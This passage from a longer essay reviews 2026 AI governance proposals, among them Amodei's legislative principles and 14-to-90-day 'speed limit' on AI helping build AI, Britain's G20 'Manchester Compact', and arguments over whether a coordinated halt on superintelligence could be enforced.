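In June 2026 Amodei called for a law that would require tests of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic said the same month that it would spend the coming months asking governments, researchers and competitors whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who dismissed the talk of AI improving itself as a "hype train".

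On 30 November Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He still opposed a pause, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. If a company took 60 days to build each model with the previous one's help, it could build about six a year without a wait, five with a 14-day wait and fewer than three with a 90-day wait. The rule would matter more as AI sped up the work. If AI cut the work to a week, even the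 14-day wait would triple the time between models.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. The two steps show that a leading company can slow down a little without collapsing, though both fall far short of a halt.

The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that companies should set the pace of AI development at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and a limit that preserved the current order would suit the company very well.

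Governments have moved more slowly. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

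The compact doesn't cap AI's abilities or call for a halt, and Britain hasn't said how it would enforce the guardrails. The compact could still make a halt easier to arrange later. China and the United States both belong to the G20, and if they accepted outside experts in their companies, they would already have agreed to one of the most sensitive parts of any treaty.

### What is left of the 2023 argument

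Stopping superintelligence would still be difficult. Recent training runs are small, which makes a halt harder than it looked in 2023, and no government has agreed to the inspections a halt would require. MIRI's researchers thought their proposed treaty could work if states adopted it at once, but admitted the political will did not exist.

Some halts would be much riskier than others. A halt that applied only to careful developers, let chip stockpiles grow and ended on a fixed date could easily do harm. A joint halt that covered both chips and research and was lifted in stages would avoid much of that danger, though it could still lead to war with a country that refused to join.

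OpenAI can hardly keep citing surveillance as a reason not to attempt a halt, because its new limits would also require it. Someone would have to check what every leading developer was training, including Chinese ones, or cautious companies would fall behind rivals that cheated. Such checks are most of what a halt requires. If they are possible, governments could use them to enforce a ban, and if not, nobody could enforce OpenAI's limits either.

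Like the Statement on Superintelligence, its proposal forbids a step until certain conditions are met. The two differ over how far companies may go before they must stop, who decides whether the conditions have been met, and whether the public must agree. If researchers never found the better monitoring methods that Pachocki wants, developers who kept their promise would stay below the first limit permanently.
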